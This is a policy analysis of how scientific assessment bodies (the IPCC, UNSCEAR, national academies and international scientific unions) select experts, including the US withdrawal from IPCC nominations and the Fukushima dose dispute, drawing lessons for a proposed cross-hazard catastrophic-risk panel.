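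How well the model selects for expertise is harder to judge, because the IPCC measures expertise least. Selectors have plenty of choice, with almost six nominations for every place. But their first pass covers a thousand CVs in three weeks, which favours people they already know of. This bias would probably be worse on a cross-hazard panel, where most candidates would come from fields the selectors don't know well.

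## What happened when the United States stopped nominating scientists?

The United States had more authors than any other country in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. Its State Department nominated American scientists and paid for the chosen ones to travel to meetings, as it had under every earlier administration. In February 2025, a few weeks before the IPCC asked for authors for the Seventh Assessment Report, the department stopped doing both, so American scientists had to find another way to become authors.

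### From a missed meeting to withdrawal

The administration's first orders affected Working Group III, which covers cutting emissions. One of its two co-chairs was Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist. The group's technical support unit handles the administrative and editorial work on its volume. Nine of the unit's ten staff were US personnel, according to Merner (2025), in *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. From 14 February the government barred all ten from IPCC work, according to a Washington Post report cited in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. Ten days later The Japan Times (2025) reported a stop-work order for government scientists taking part in IPCC assessments.

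The administration also kept the US delegation, including Calvin, away from that month's plenary in Hangzhou, as Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* reported. Member governments make the IPCC's decisions at its plenaries, and the United States had not missed one since the panel was founded in 1988. The other governments agreed on the outlines of all three volumes without it.

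NASA later ended the support unit's contract and abolished the post of chief scientist, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US withdrawal. Calvin lost her job at NASA but stayed as co-chair. Governments had elected the co-chairs in 2023, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, saw "no route to her leaving that role", according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. The IPCC (2025) added about 900,000 Swiss francs to its budget for a unit in Malaysia to do the support work. The money came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, and from contributions the United States had made in 2023 and 2024.

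The United States missed the next plenary too, in Lima in October 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directing federal agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, including the IPCC, "as soon as possible". But the IPCC has no procedure for leaving. It replied the next day that participation was voluntary and open to any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". The memorandum changed little in practice, because the United States had already stopped coming and a later administration could return by sending a delegation. The United States was absent again from the Bangkok plenary in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid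 US Pull Back* (2026).

### How universities took over the nominations

In March 2025, the month the IPCC opened its call for authors, ten American universities, colleges and research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a large association of Earth and space scientists, agreed to host it. All ten founders were already IPCC observer organisations, so each had the right to nominate.

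The alliance accepted applications through a web portal from 20 March to 4 April. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) invited any expert who was a US citizen or worked at a US institution to apply, so applicants didn't need a post at one of the alliance's ten members. It also encouraged people to apply through the US government, since it was still unclear whether there would be a federal process. In the end there was none, because the State Department cancelled it.

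The alliance sent the IPCC more than 280 names, about 7.5 per cent of all the nominations the IPCC received. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives the total as 284 nominations in one place and 282 authors in another. The difference is unexplained, but two people may have been nominated for two roles each.

The alliance's nominees seem to have been selected at about the same rate as nominees worldwide. If the alliance had nominated all 55 authors whom Tandon found at US institutions, about 19 per cent of its nominees would have been selected, slightly above the worldwide rate. The true rate may be a little lower, because other observer organisations and the Bureau could also nominate Americans. There is no sign that the selectors penalised nominees for lacking their government's support.

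In December 2025 the alliance nominated 33 more people, this time for a report on methods for measuring carbon dioxide removal. The IPCC finalized the author list at the end of January 2026, according to its *Progress Report TFI* (2026), so the alliance's nominees were still under consideration when Trump announced the withdrawal.

The alliance could act so quickly only because its founders already had observer status. AGU itself did not, and neither did Emory University, which later joined. Both applied after the Hangzhou meeting and had to wait for the plenary in Lima to admit them, six months after the deadline for authors (IPCC, 2026, draft session report). If no American university had registered before 2025, the alliance would have had no right to nominate its applicants.

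### How many American authors are there?

Published counts of Americans in the IPCC's current cycle, which cover different groups of people, range from 46 to more than 70. One widely shared claim is that the number has fallen by 80 per cent.

| Figure | Who it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Authors working in the US, Sixth Assessment | Tandon |
| 55 | Authors working in the US, three main volumes of the Seventh | Tandon |
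| 46 | "American researchers" on the same three volumes, probably citizens | Inside Climate News |
| More than 70 | US citizens and US-based experts in any IPCC author, editor or committee role | AGU |

Inside Climate News published the figure of 46 in August 2025, citing the IPCC's records, but didn't explain whom it covered. It also reported that the United States still had more authors than any other country. Britain has slightly more by workplace, but the claim could be true by citizenship, so 46 is probably a count of citizens. If so, only the 55 would include an Italian citizen at an American university, and only the 46 would include an American at Oxford.

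The alliance's January 2026 figure of more than 70 is broader because it includes both US citizens and people based in the United States, and covers other reports and committees as well as the three main volumes. Adding the five American authors on a special report on cities to the 55 gives 60. Americans working abroad, committee members and authors on other reports could easily make up the rest. The two figures are therefore compatible, and the rise from 46 to 70 doesn't mean that the IPCC recruited more Americans that autumn.

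The 80 per cent figure comes from a mistaken headline. Inside Climate News compared the 46 with 210 American scientists in the Fifth Assessment cycle, a fall of 78 per cent over two cycles. hatrack (2025), a user of the forum Democratic Underground, reposted the article in *American Scientists Continue To Contribute To Next IPCC Assessment* under a headline that put the numbers "Down 80% From Last Cycle", a claim that wasn't in the article. The article also didn't explain whether the 210 and the 46 cover the same roles and reports, so even the two-cycle figure is uncertain.

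Tandon's counts give a better comparison with the last cycle because both go by workplace and cover the main volumes. The number fell by about a quarter, from 74 to 55. Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers professor who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that the total was as high as in the previous cycle, which doesn't fit these counts. *The IPCC’s turbulent life after Trump* (Roston, 2026) likewise sets the 74 of the last cycle beside "more than 70" now, but this compares a narrow count with a broad one.

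The State Department also doesn't account for the whole fall. Developed countries supplied roughly 404 authors to the Sixth Assessment and 324 to the Seventh, a drop of 20 per cent. If American numbers had fallen at the same rate, there would be about 59 authors at US institutions, only four more than there are. The estimate is rough, because the IPCC's regional figures seem to be based on citizenship and Tandon's on workplace. Still, it supports McElwee's other remark, that lost federal support can't explain all of the decline. She also wasn't worried by the decline, because it had "made space for other folks".

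### What the universities could not replace

The losses are much heavier among federal scientists. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the main US agency for weather and ocean science, had eight authors in the Sixth Assessment and has one in the Seventh. The IPCC lists that author as at NOAA "until April 30, 2025 – then retired". The description fits Libby Jewett, who founded NOAA's ocean acidification programme. Inside Climate News' *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump’s Treaty Withdrawals* describes her as an incoming IPCC author who retired in early 2025.

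NOAA therefore accounts for seven of the 19 authors that the United States lost. Excluding NOAA, the American total fell from 66 to 54, or 18 per cent, slightly less than the drop for developed countries. The alliance seems to have kept scientists outside the agency in the IPCC at about the rate one would have expected anyway. NOAA's own staff could also fill in the alliance's form, but a nomination could do little for them because their employer forbade the work.

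Travel was a problem for everyone, since the IPCC's travel money is for authors from poorer countries. At a meeting for the cities report in Osaka in March 2025, one US scientist said he would pay his own way if he had to, according to Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC*. So far, AGU and the alliance have raised travel money, and philanthropists have paid for the cities report's American authors to attend in person. But the bill will grow. If each of the 55 authors goes to four meetings, somebody has to pay for 220 trips. Donors can also stop giving more easily than a government can drop a standing budget line. The IPCC's trust fund can't easily help, since it has shrunk by about 30 per cent in recent years, partly through the loss of US money, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*.

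Nobody can replace the US government in the plenary, because observer organisations have no vote there. Unless the United States returns, it will have no say over the wording of the summaries.

Some scientists see an advantage in the US withdrawal. Daniele Visioni, an Italian-born climate scientist at Cornell and an author of the new report, told Inside Climate News that the government was only "depriving themselves of the opportunity to influence these reports". A hostile delegation might have spent the approval meetings defending fossil fuels. But Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton, a long-standing IPCC participant, regrets the withdrawal and thinks the process can cope with such governments.

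Visioni is probably right about the text, at least while this administration lasts. But governments approve the summary partly so that they can't easily disown it later. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers, made a similar point in the Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *President Trump Pulls U.S. Out of Global Climate Treaty*, saying that the United States is no longer "signing onto a broadly accepted assessment of the science". A future American negotiator who dislikes a finding can say that Washington never agreed to it, even if Americans wrote the chapter. American states and cities can still use the report, so it could still have some political influence in the country.

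The authors have stayed. In April 2026 Roston again said that more than 70 US scientists were working on the reports, and that most had come through the alliance's network. By September the alliance was running a webinar on how to review the first drafts of the main volumes. In October governments failed to agree on a timetable and a budget, and Skea suspended their plenary in Addis Ababa. A few days later the alliance's steering committee thanked the authors and urged governments to let the work continue.

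### Lessons for a new panel

A second nomination route kept American scientists in the IPCC, though not their government. A cross-hazard panel would need to set up the same protection in advance. It should give universities and scientific unions the right to nominate before any government leaves, because admitting them afterwards may take longer than the call for experts stays open. It should also have a travel fund for any selected expert whose government refuses to pay, including experts from rich countries.

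A cap like the one at IPBES, which Trump's memorandum also covers, could undo much of this, and it might be reached if just one large country stopped nominating experts. Americans at US institutions make up about 8 per cent of the IPCC's new author list. At Kuala Lumpur, 14 per cent of experts were backed only by an observer organisation. Allowing for some overlap, the two groups add up to around 20 per cent, which is the IPBES limit.

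Universities would also be less able to replace federal experts on some hazards than they were on climate. The United States has many climate scientists outside government, who could fill most of the places that federal staff left, but far fewer people outside government who know how its nuclear weapons work. If the government barred the staff of its weapons laboratories from a cross-hazard panel, an alliance of universities could nominate physicists and historians, but few people with recent experience of the weapons systems.

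The American case was also a fairly mild test. Trump's memorandum applies to federal agencies, not universities, so professors could still take part. Even so, Visioni worried that the government might treat IPCC authors as enemies and keep him out of the country, and McElwee wanted assurance that officials would not tell authors what they could do. In a country where the government runs the universities, a similar order would probably keep professors out too.

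## How do state delegations work in UNSCEAR?

UNSCEAR's member states choose their own delegates. If a government lost interest, its seat would stay empty because universities could not fill it. In the IPCC, by contrast, American scientists kept their places because universities could nominate them when the State Department would not.

The committee reviews how much ionising radiation people receive and how it affects them. This radiation, which has enough energy to damage DNA, comes from sources such as X-ray machines, radon gas and nuclear accidents. UNSCEAR sets no dose limits, but the bodies that set them rely on its reports.

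### From a government's choice to a published report

The UN General Assembly names UNSCEAR's member states. Under the founding resolution of 1955, each government designates one scientist as its representative and can add alternates and advisers. Nobody outside the government reviews the choice. The delegations meet in Vienna for about a week each year.

Groups of experts do most of the drafting between sessions. In 2019 the committee endorsed a plan to study second cancers, which radiotherapy for a first cancer may cause years later. The group that wrote the study had 37 experts from 17 countries, including four critical reviewers, according to UNSCEAR's 2024 report to the General Assembly. Four observers from the World Health Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) joined them. The IAEA is a UN-linked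 agency that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and issues safety standards. The ICRP is a body of specialists that recommends dose limits. The group revised its draft substantially after many comments, and the committee approved it in May 2024.

The delegations can shape a study long before they approve it. They comment on its scope and structure, and sometimes on which questions it will answer. In 2024, for example, they accepted that a group working on heart and circulatory disease would not project lifetime risks, because the data were too mixed.

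A state can have a seat on the committee without having an expert in every drafting group. The group on public exposure had 57 experts from 20 countries, but the group on cancer epidemiology had 27 from eight. At least 23 of the 31 member states therefore had nobody in the second group. Their delegates could still object at the annual session, where objections matter because the committee works largely by consensus.

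States don't control the secretariat, which plans and manages the evaluations, according to the UN's internal auditors (OIOS). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides the secretariat, which had a regular budget of about $1.2 million in 2025, and appoints its head, the Scientific Secretary. In 2018 UNEP took so long to fill this post that the committee had to postpone its session. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019), adopted in December 2018, criticised UNEP for the delay. The delegates also asked OIOS to look into the recruitment, to make sure that the person chosen would have scientific credibility. They evidently thought that their own scientific standing was not enough without a credible Scientific Secretary.

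### Why the seats went to states

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands and misjudged its power. Radioactive dust fell on people on nearby atolls and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. More than 35 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The scientific committees of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, seemed likely to take up the issue. The General Assembly then created UNSCEAR in December 1955, as the historian Herran recounts in *From military surveillance to citizen counter-expertise*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, all had seats.

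UNSCEAR's seats went to states, so each nuclear power on the committee could choose its own spokesman. The first American representative, Shields Warren, had run the biology and medicine division of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built and tested American nuclear weapons. The chemist Linus Pauling, who published estimates of the harm from fallout and campaigned against testing, could have joined the committee only if the US government had sent him.

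Governments could also use a committee to delay decisions. Herran points to work by Soraya Boudia, Jacob Hamblin and Toshihiro Higuchi on UNSCEAR's part in delaying a test ban. While scientists were still studying the effects of fallout, a government could say that it was too early to decide. *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, a conference paper by Herran (2013), goes further and describes diplomatic strategies and "intelligence techniques" for controlling the committee's scientific debate and public image.

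The nuclear powers also had most of the data. For its first report, in 1958, UNSCEAR drew a world map of strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that collects in bones. The map used readings from 350 stations, most of them in an existing American network. The United States had begun this kind of monitoring to track other countries' nuclear programmes. Even a committee of independent scientists would have needed American readings to draw the map.

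But the design didn't give the United States lasting control of the debate over radiation risk. Soviet scientists were rebuilding their radiation biology and genetics, and the Soviet Union increasingly challenged American risk judgements at the UN. Experts also became more cautious about low doses, which made it harder for the Eisenhower administration to defend atmospheric tests. In a 2010 debate, Australia's delegate credited the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports with laying the scientific groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to the United Nations' *Amid ‘Renaissance of Nuclear Energy’, Users Eager to Evaluate Risk* (2010). A member state's praise for its own committee is probably generous. Still, if the nuclear powers wanted UNSCEAR mainly to delay a ban, it served that purpose for only a few years.

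It is also unclear how much of the governments' influence on UNSCEAR came from their seats on it. The US National Academy of Sciences has no state members, yet it negotiated its 1956 study of radiation with the Atomic Energy Commission. In the 1950s, nobody could study fallout properly without help from the governments that caused it.

### From 15 members to 31

The General Assembly has enlarged the committee four times.

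| Year | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Soviet Union, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | 15 |
| 1973 | Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan, West Germany | 20 |
| 1986 | China | 21 |
| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 |
| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 |

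Russia, Germany and Slovakia inherited the seats of the Soviet Union, West Germany and Czechoslovakia. Thirteen of the 31 members are European, counting Russia, and three are African. Of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea are not members.

The Soviet seat passed to Russia alone, so Ukraine and Belarus, two of the countries that suffered most from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, were not members for years while the committee assessed its effects. In 2010 Ukraine complained that as an observer it could contribute little to the discussions and nothing to the decisions. It became a full member in 2011.

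By then the General Assembly had asked the committee for "detailed, objective and transparent criteria" that would apply equally to old and new members. The committee replied in August 2010 that 20 of its 21 members had come to that year's session and that one, which it didn't name, had contributed nothing in ten years. Seats belong to states until the Assembly decides otherwise, so the committee could not give the inactive member's seat to another state, and all 21 members kept theirs.

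The committee was much stricter about newcomers. It thought its size was about right for a body that works by consensus, and feared that adding many members would slow it down. It also expected to have to limit the size of delegations, and so lose expertise. The secretariat had taken ten years to gain one extra post. The committee proposed to make more use of scientists from the six applicant countries without offering those countries full membership. The scientists could help draft documents, attend as observers for particular topics, or join another country's delegation, as Czech scientists had joined Slovakia's.

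These worries were reasonable, but they came from people who already had seats. The committee noted that its conclusions were those of the 20 members present, not necessarily those of the six states waiting to join.

The debate at the General Assembly that October showed how quickly criteria for experts turn into disputes between states. India said that the committee had asked it, the day before the session, to present its record against the new criteria, because it had proved its scientific ability but hadn't supplied the data requested. It replied that security concerns could oblige a state to withhold information, and that it would not share its seat with a neighbour. Indonesia warned that judging "who should be in" and "who should be out" could look like an attempt to politicise the committee. Pakistan objected to the numbers. The original 15 members had made up nearly a fifth of the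 UN, by its reckoning, whereas 21 members in 2010 made up 11 per cent. (The present 31 make up 16 per cent.)

The Assembly admitted all six applicants the next year, and later wrote a procedure for adding more members. A state can express interest at any time, but the Secretary-General sends the Assembly a list of applicants only once every ten years. Each listed state then sends one scientist as an observer, who describes in the first year what the country could contribute. The Assembly decides in the fourth year, after hearing the committee's advice and reviewing the cost.

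Suppose that Kenya, which isn't a member, had applied in 2018 because one of its scientists was doing good work on radon in homes. It would have missed the first list, which went out in 2017, and the next is due in 2027. Kenya could get a seat in about 2031, 13 years after applying. Its radon specialist could help draft documents before then, as scientists from any country can, but she would have no say in whether the committee approved them.

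### The dispute over Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. UNSCEAR decided to assess the radiation doses and their likely effects. Japan had been a member since 1955, which probably helped the committee get data but gave critics a reason to doubt its independence from the Japanese government.

The committee set up a coordination group, and well over 200 scientists worked as volunteers. The IAEA, the World Meteorological Organization and the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also helped. The committee's chair, Carl-Magnus Larsson, who headed Australia's radiation protection agency, presented the findings in October 2013 (UN General Assembly, *Summary record of the 14th meeting*, 2013). Adults in Japan had received less than 10 millisieverts on average, and one-year-old infants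 10 to 15. People worldwide receive about 2.4 millisieverts a year from background radiation. Evacuation had cut doses by up to 90 per cent but had greatly harmed people's social and mental well-being. Models implied a small increase in cancer, but the committee did not expect it to be detectable.

In July 2013 the Belgian broadcaster RTBF had already reported that members of Belgium's delegation came home indignant from that year's session. They thought the draft played down the consequences of the accident and fell short of what scientists had learned from Chernobyl, particularly about low doses.

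In October, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning federation of doctors, published a longer critique with its American affiliate. The doctors argued that UNSCEAR had relied too much on the Japanese authorities for its figures for released radioactivity and contaminated food, and too much on the plant's operator, TEPCO, for workers' doses. They also wanted the committee to say how many people would get cancer.

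The last complaint is partly about how to present a calculation both sides could accept. Suppose an accident gives two million people 10 millisieverts each. By a common rule of thumb, a dose of 1,000 millisieverts adds about five percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. Ten millisieverts would then add 0.05 points, or about 1,000 deaths among the two million. But cancer causes about a quarter of all deaths in developed countries, so around 500,000 of these people would die of it anyway, and no survey could pick out the extra 1,000. A campaigner who writes that the accident will probably kill 1,000 people and a committee that writes that it expects no discernible increase can therefore both be telling the truth.

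UNSCEAR had advised in 2012 against multiplying very small doses by very large populations in this way, because nobody has measured the risk directly at such doses. This position is scientifically defensible, and it also spares governments an alarming headline. A committee with different members might have published the number with a warning about its uncertainty.

The complaints about data have more to do with access than with the choice of experts. According to Herran, the tsunami damaged 95 per cent of the region's monitoring stations, and the temporary ones set up by the government and TEPCO produced no estimate of the release for two weeks. Safecast volunteers built their own Geiger counters and recorded 45 million measurements. Activists pointed out that these differed from the official figures by up to 30 per cent. That discrepancy is real, but it would not make an average dose of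 10 millisieverts dangerous. For most places UNSCEAR could also use measurements of ground contamination, so its results depended less on the disputed estimate of the release. The estimate mattered more for people who had left before anyone took measurements.

The committee conceded that the critics had a point about the workers. Larsson told the General Assembly that the workers' recorded doses might be about 20 per cent too low, because data were missing for some substances that decayed within days.

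The charge that the wrong people wrote the report is harder to check. Beyond Nuclear International's *Vested interests* (2021), an article on an anti-nuclear campaign site, says that the IAEA, the ICRP and UNSCEAR formed a "monolithic bloc" through alliances and co-options after Chernobyl. The three bodies work closely together, and observers from the IAEA or the ICRP sat in at least four of the five expert groups that UNSCEAR described in 2024. But there were few observers (the group on second cancers, for example, had four alongside 37 experts), and the Belgian protest doesn't fit the claim that the three bodies are a bloc.

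| Objection | What it concerns | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR is too close to the IAEA and the ICRP | Selection | Drafters without ties to either body |
| The draft played down the risk from low doses | Science, though the choice of drafters may affect the emphasis | Larger studies of exposed people |
| The figures on the release and on food came from Japanese authorities | Access to data | Independent measurements |
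| Workers' doses came from the plant's operator | Access to data | Independent checks of the records |
| The report gave no expected number of cancers | Method and presentation | Publishing the number with its uncertainty |

Only the first objection is purely about how delegates are chosen. Replacing every delegate would not have produced any new measurements from the first two weeks after the accident.

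UNSCEAR answered mainly by reviewing new research. In papers published in 2015, 2016 and 2017, it concluded that no later study overturned its main findings. A full update in March 2021 drew on many more measurements of people and places, and its dose estimates were mostly similar to the earlier ones or lower. It found no documented harm to residents' health directly caused by radiation. Doctors had by then found far more thyroid cancer in Fukushima's children than normally expected, but the committee thought the high count was probably due mainly to very sensitive ultrasound screening, which detects tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed.

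The update makes the original dose estimates look sound, which weakens the suspicion that the committee skewed them to please Japan. It is less useful for judging the committee's independence, because the committee was reviewing its own work. A review by scientists not chosen by any member state would have been more convincing, whatever its conclusion.

### How independent and how expert is the committee?

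UNSCEAR's rules make it the least independent of the four models, since a government can pick its delegates for any reason and replace them when it likes. In practice, delegates have been more independent than the rules suggest. Belgium's delegates publicly disagreed with findings that the committee had just agreed on, and Belgium doesn't seem to have lost influence as a result. The committee elected a Belgian, Sarah Baatout, as its chair in 2024. A delegation that objects also has more power than a single IPCC author, because the other delegations need its consent. A government that wanted a finding softened would have the same power, and a negotiation in a closed session might leave few traces.

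The delegates' similar backgrounds may be a bigger problem than direct orders from governments. Many work for national radiation agencies, regulators or nuclear research centres. Larsson ran a regulator, and Baatout works at Belgium's nuclear research centre. Two commissioners of France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, were invited to the annual meeting of national representatives, according to its web page *The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR)*. Although a regulator is separate from the nuclear industry, and a good one makes trouble for it, a regulator has some stake in how serious an accident appears because it has licensed reactors and told the public that they are safe enough.

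Outsiders can't easily tell how much this narrows the range of views. The IPCC publishes how many people governments and others nominated and how many it chose. UNSCEAR publishes the names of its delegates, but states need not disclose who else they considered. If a health ministry passed over its country's best-known critic of nuclear power, no list of rejected candidates would show it.

The same agencies are also why the committee is so expert. They measure doses, keep registers of exposed workers and pay people to spend whole careers on the subject. In 2010 member states were sending more than 100 experts to the annual meetings at no cost to the rest of the UN. A delegate from a radiation institute can usually treat UNSCEAR as part of the job, while an IPCC author often has to fit the work around a university job.

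UNSCEAR's delegation system would be difficult to copy for a cross-hazard panel. The 2024 session had about six scientists per attending state, which is plenty for one subject, but a delegation of that size could not include a specialist for each of the panel's eight hazards. Larger delegations would make consensus harder, and most countries don't have an agency for supervolcanoes or AI that could lend its staff for years.

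On radiation, the committee is probably most reliable on questions that measurements can settle, such as the dose people received. It deserves less deference on matters of emphasis, such as whether to publish an estimated number of deaths, because people from the same kind of agency are likely to make the same choice.

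## How do academies and scientific unions choose experts?

Because each government picks its own delegates to UNSCEAR, many come from agencies that regulate radiation. National academies and scientific unions can nominate people whom no ministry would send. An academy is a society of eminent scientists who elect new members, and many academies also advise governments. A scientific union links researchers in one field, such as physics or psychology, across countries.

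Academies work together through two worldwide networks. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) has 153 member academies of science, medicine and engineering, with more than 30,000 elected members, according to McGrath, Kosti and Koelbl (2026), in *Annual Report 2025*. The academies elect its six-member board. The International Science Council (ISC) has over 250 member organisations, including unions as well as academies, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). At the end of 2020 it had 41 unions and associations as full members, and 146 academies, research councils and similar bodies, according to its page *ISC Members*.

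The unions could matter a good deal to a cross-hazard panel because they can nominate experts whom governments miss. In the invented example of Lucía Paredes, a union of volcanologists nominated her when her ministry did not. The real international association of volcanologists is part of the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics, which belongs to the ISC.

Both networks nominate people to panels that others run, but they have no say over who gets a place. They also run their own studies, for which they choose the members and decide when the report is ready.

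### Putting names forward

In 2024 the IPCC invited the ISC to nominate experts for its scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur. In its *Call for experts to participate in the scoping meeting*, the ISC asked its members to send names and CVs by 3 June. ISC staff then had to review every nomination and upload it to the IPCC, whose Bureau chose the participants.

A nominating body may have little effect on who is selected. Five of Future Earth's 27 nominees for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment were chosen, but it also lists 25 other authors and editors from its networks whom it had not nominated. One is Pamela McElwee, who chairs the American universities' alliance. Well-connected scientists usually have several routes to selection, so a nomination from a scientific body probably matters most to scientists whose governments ignore them. The InterAcademy Partnership treats its own IPCC nominations as a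 fallback for scientists who can find no other suitable channel.

The ISC's nomination rules vary from call to call. In June 2026 it sought reviewers for the UN's next Global Sustainable Development Report. Fifteen scientists appointed by the Secretary-General are writing the report, and the ISC organises only the review. Its *Call for nominations* (2026) accepted names from its members, its affiliated bodies and a dozen partner organisations, but not self-nominations. For a foresight panel run with the UN Environment Programme, nominees could come from outside the ISC's networks but needed a member to nominate them, according to UArctic's *Nominate experts to UNEP-ISC foresight expert panel*. The ISC allowed self-nominations when it sought people to inform the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board on subjects such as AI verification, according to IASC's *Call for nominations of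 experts and resources*.

Open calls suit AI better than closed ones because an AI safety researcher at a company may have no link to any academy or union, whereas a soil scientist probably belongs to a society that is a member of a union.

### Forming their own expert groups

In 2018 the IAP planned a study of how universities and funders evaluate research. After picking two co-chairs, a South African engineer and a British physicist, it asked academies to nominate 10 to 12 more people. The Royal Irish Academy's *Call For Nominations Of Experts* (2018) gave Irish candidates 20 days to apply. The co-chairs of the IAP's research arm would then draw up a list for its board to approve. Members could expect five to seven meetings over about two years, with their travel paid.

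The IAP appoints the members itself but relies on the nominating academy to check them for conflicts of interest. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026) argues that the academy knows its candidate best. That is true, but the academy must then look for conflicts in someone it has just recommended.

The International Science Council chose a 14-member panel for a study of gender equality from more than 270 candidates in its members' networks. The IAP re-formed its biosecurity working group in 2025 with experts nominated by its member academies. That group is probably the closest either network has to a group on global catastrophic risk, though it covers only one hazard.

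### The committee procedure of the US National Academies

The United States has the most developed version of academy nomination. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine produce reports for federal agencies and other sponsors, and each report has its own committee.

Suppose a federal agency pays for a study of supervolcanoes. The academy's staff collect suggestions and draw up a provisional committee of 14, and they may have many candidates to choose from. A committee on misinformation about science drew over 350 nominations for its 14 places, according to Social Science Space's *NAS Announces Committee Studying Misinformation on Science* (2022).

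The Academies put the provisional names online, and anyone has 20 days to comment. Meanwhile, the 14 provisional members fill in confidential forms about their interests and possible biases. At their first meeting, they discuss the committee's balance in a closed session. If they notice that nine of them study eruptions and nobody knows about food supplies, the Academies add a crop scientist, which opens another 20 days of comment, according to their page *Provide Comments on a Project*. The Academies formally approve the committee only after such changes, according to their leaflet *Our Study Process* (2016), and they keep screening for conflicts of interest until the study ends. Outside experts review the committee's draft.

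Federal law sets part of this procedure. *Federal Research* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the Academies sought an exemption in the 1990s from the rules for federal advisory committees, mainly to keep "sole authority in appointing committee members" and to work free of the sponsoring agencies' influence. Congress agreed in *Public Law 105-153* (1997), with conditions. An agency may not use a committee's advice if any agency managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must publish members' names and short biographies and let the public comment, before the appointments if possible. GAO notes that they must also name the outside reviewers.

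This process protects independence well because the agency that pays can't choose the members, and outsiders can see who they are in time to object. By contrast, the IPCC publishes its authors' names after it has selected them, and UNSCEAR's member states never have to explain their choices.

Public comment mostly helps people with the time and motive to use it. When the Academies formed a committee to review a federal assessment of formaldehyde, the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, objected to the process, the staff member in charge, the committee's balance and several of its members. Its *NASEM Committee Procedural Comment* warned that the process could damage the Academies' reputation. The group represented companies with money at stake, which doesn't make its complaints wrong, but no equally well-funded group speaks for people who breathe formaldehyde. On a cross-hazard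 panel, AI companies would surely read the list of provisional members more closely than people concerned about volcanoes would. The Academies also make the final decision, and because the disclosures and the balance discussion are confidential, critics can't check how the Academies dealt with an objection.

### Scientists from both blocs on nuclear war

The unions have already run one assessment of a global catastrophic risk. In 1982 the International Council of Scientific Unions, a forerunner of the ISC, asked its environmental committee, SCOPE, to study the environmental effects of nuclear war, in a project SCOPE called ENUWAR. Frederick Warner, a British chemical engineer, chaired the steering committee. Its members included Georgy Skryabin of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the American geographer Gilbert White and the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, one of the first to warn about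 smoke from burning cities.

Scientists from both blocs could take part because the American and Soviet academies already belonged to the council. Governments did not have to negotiate a new body, although Soviet scientists still needed official permission to travel. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries contributed, and the organisers held workshops in several countries, including one in Leningrad. The two volumes of *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* came out in 1985 and 1986, three to four years after the council's request.

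The study concluded that a large nuclear war could kill more people through famine than through blast, fire and radiation. Smoke would block sunlight, and a temperature drop of only a few degrees during the growing season could ruin staple crops. People in countries that were not bombed would starve too, partly because trade in food and fertiliser would stop.

The project is the best evidence that academy nomination can work on a subject where governments are enemies. Neither superpower had to approve the text, whereas state delegations might have taken years to agree on a sentence about targets. But the agreement between East and West was slightly weaker evidence than it seemed, because the leading Soviet climate model was a simplified version of an American one, so the two sides' results were not fully independent. The scientists also had to assume how many weapons would hit which targets,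 since the real war plans were secret.

### A review of the IPCC in under six months

In early 2010 the IPCC was being criticised for its mistake about Himalayan glaciers. On 10 March the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures. Academies had set up the council to advise international organisations, and it later became part of the IAP.

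*Knowledge and Diplomacy* (National Research Council, 2002) describes the council's rules. Staff write to all the academies for names. The client may also suggest people, but two-thirds of the council's board must approve the list, unless the board leaves the decision to its two co-chairs. Outside reviewers later read the panel's draft report, and two monitors decide which of the reviewers' comments the panel has to answer.

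In 2010 this process produced a committee of 12, chaired by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton. It reported on 30 August, less than six months after the request. The IAP's 2018 study was meant to take four times as long. The 2010 committee worked faster because it examined one organisation's procedures and did not have to assess climate science, and because governments wanted the report before an IPCC plenary that October.

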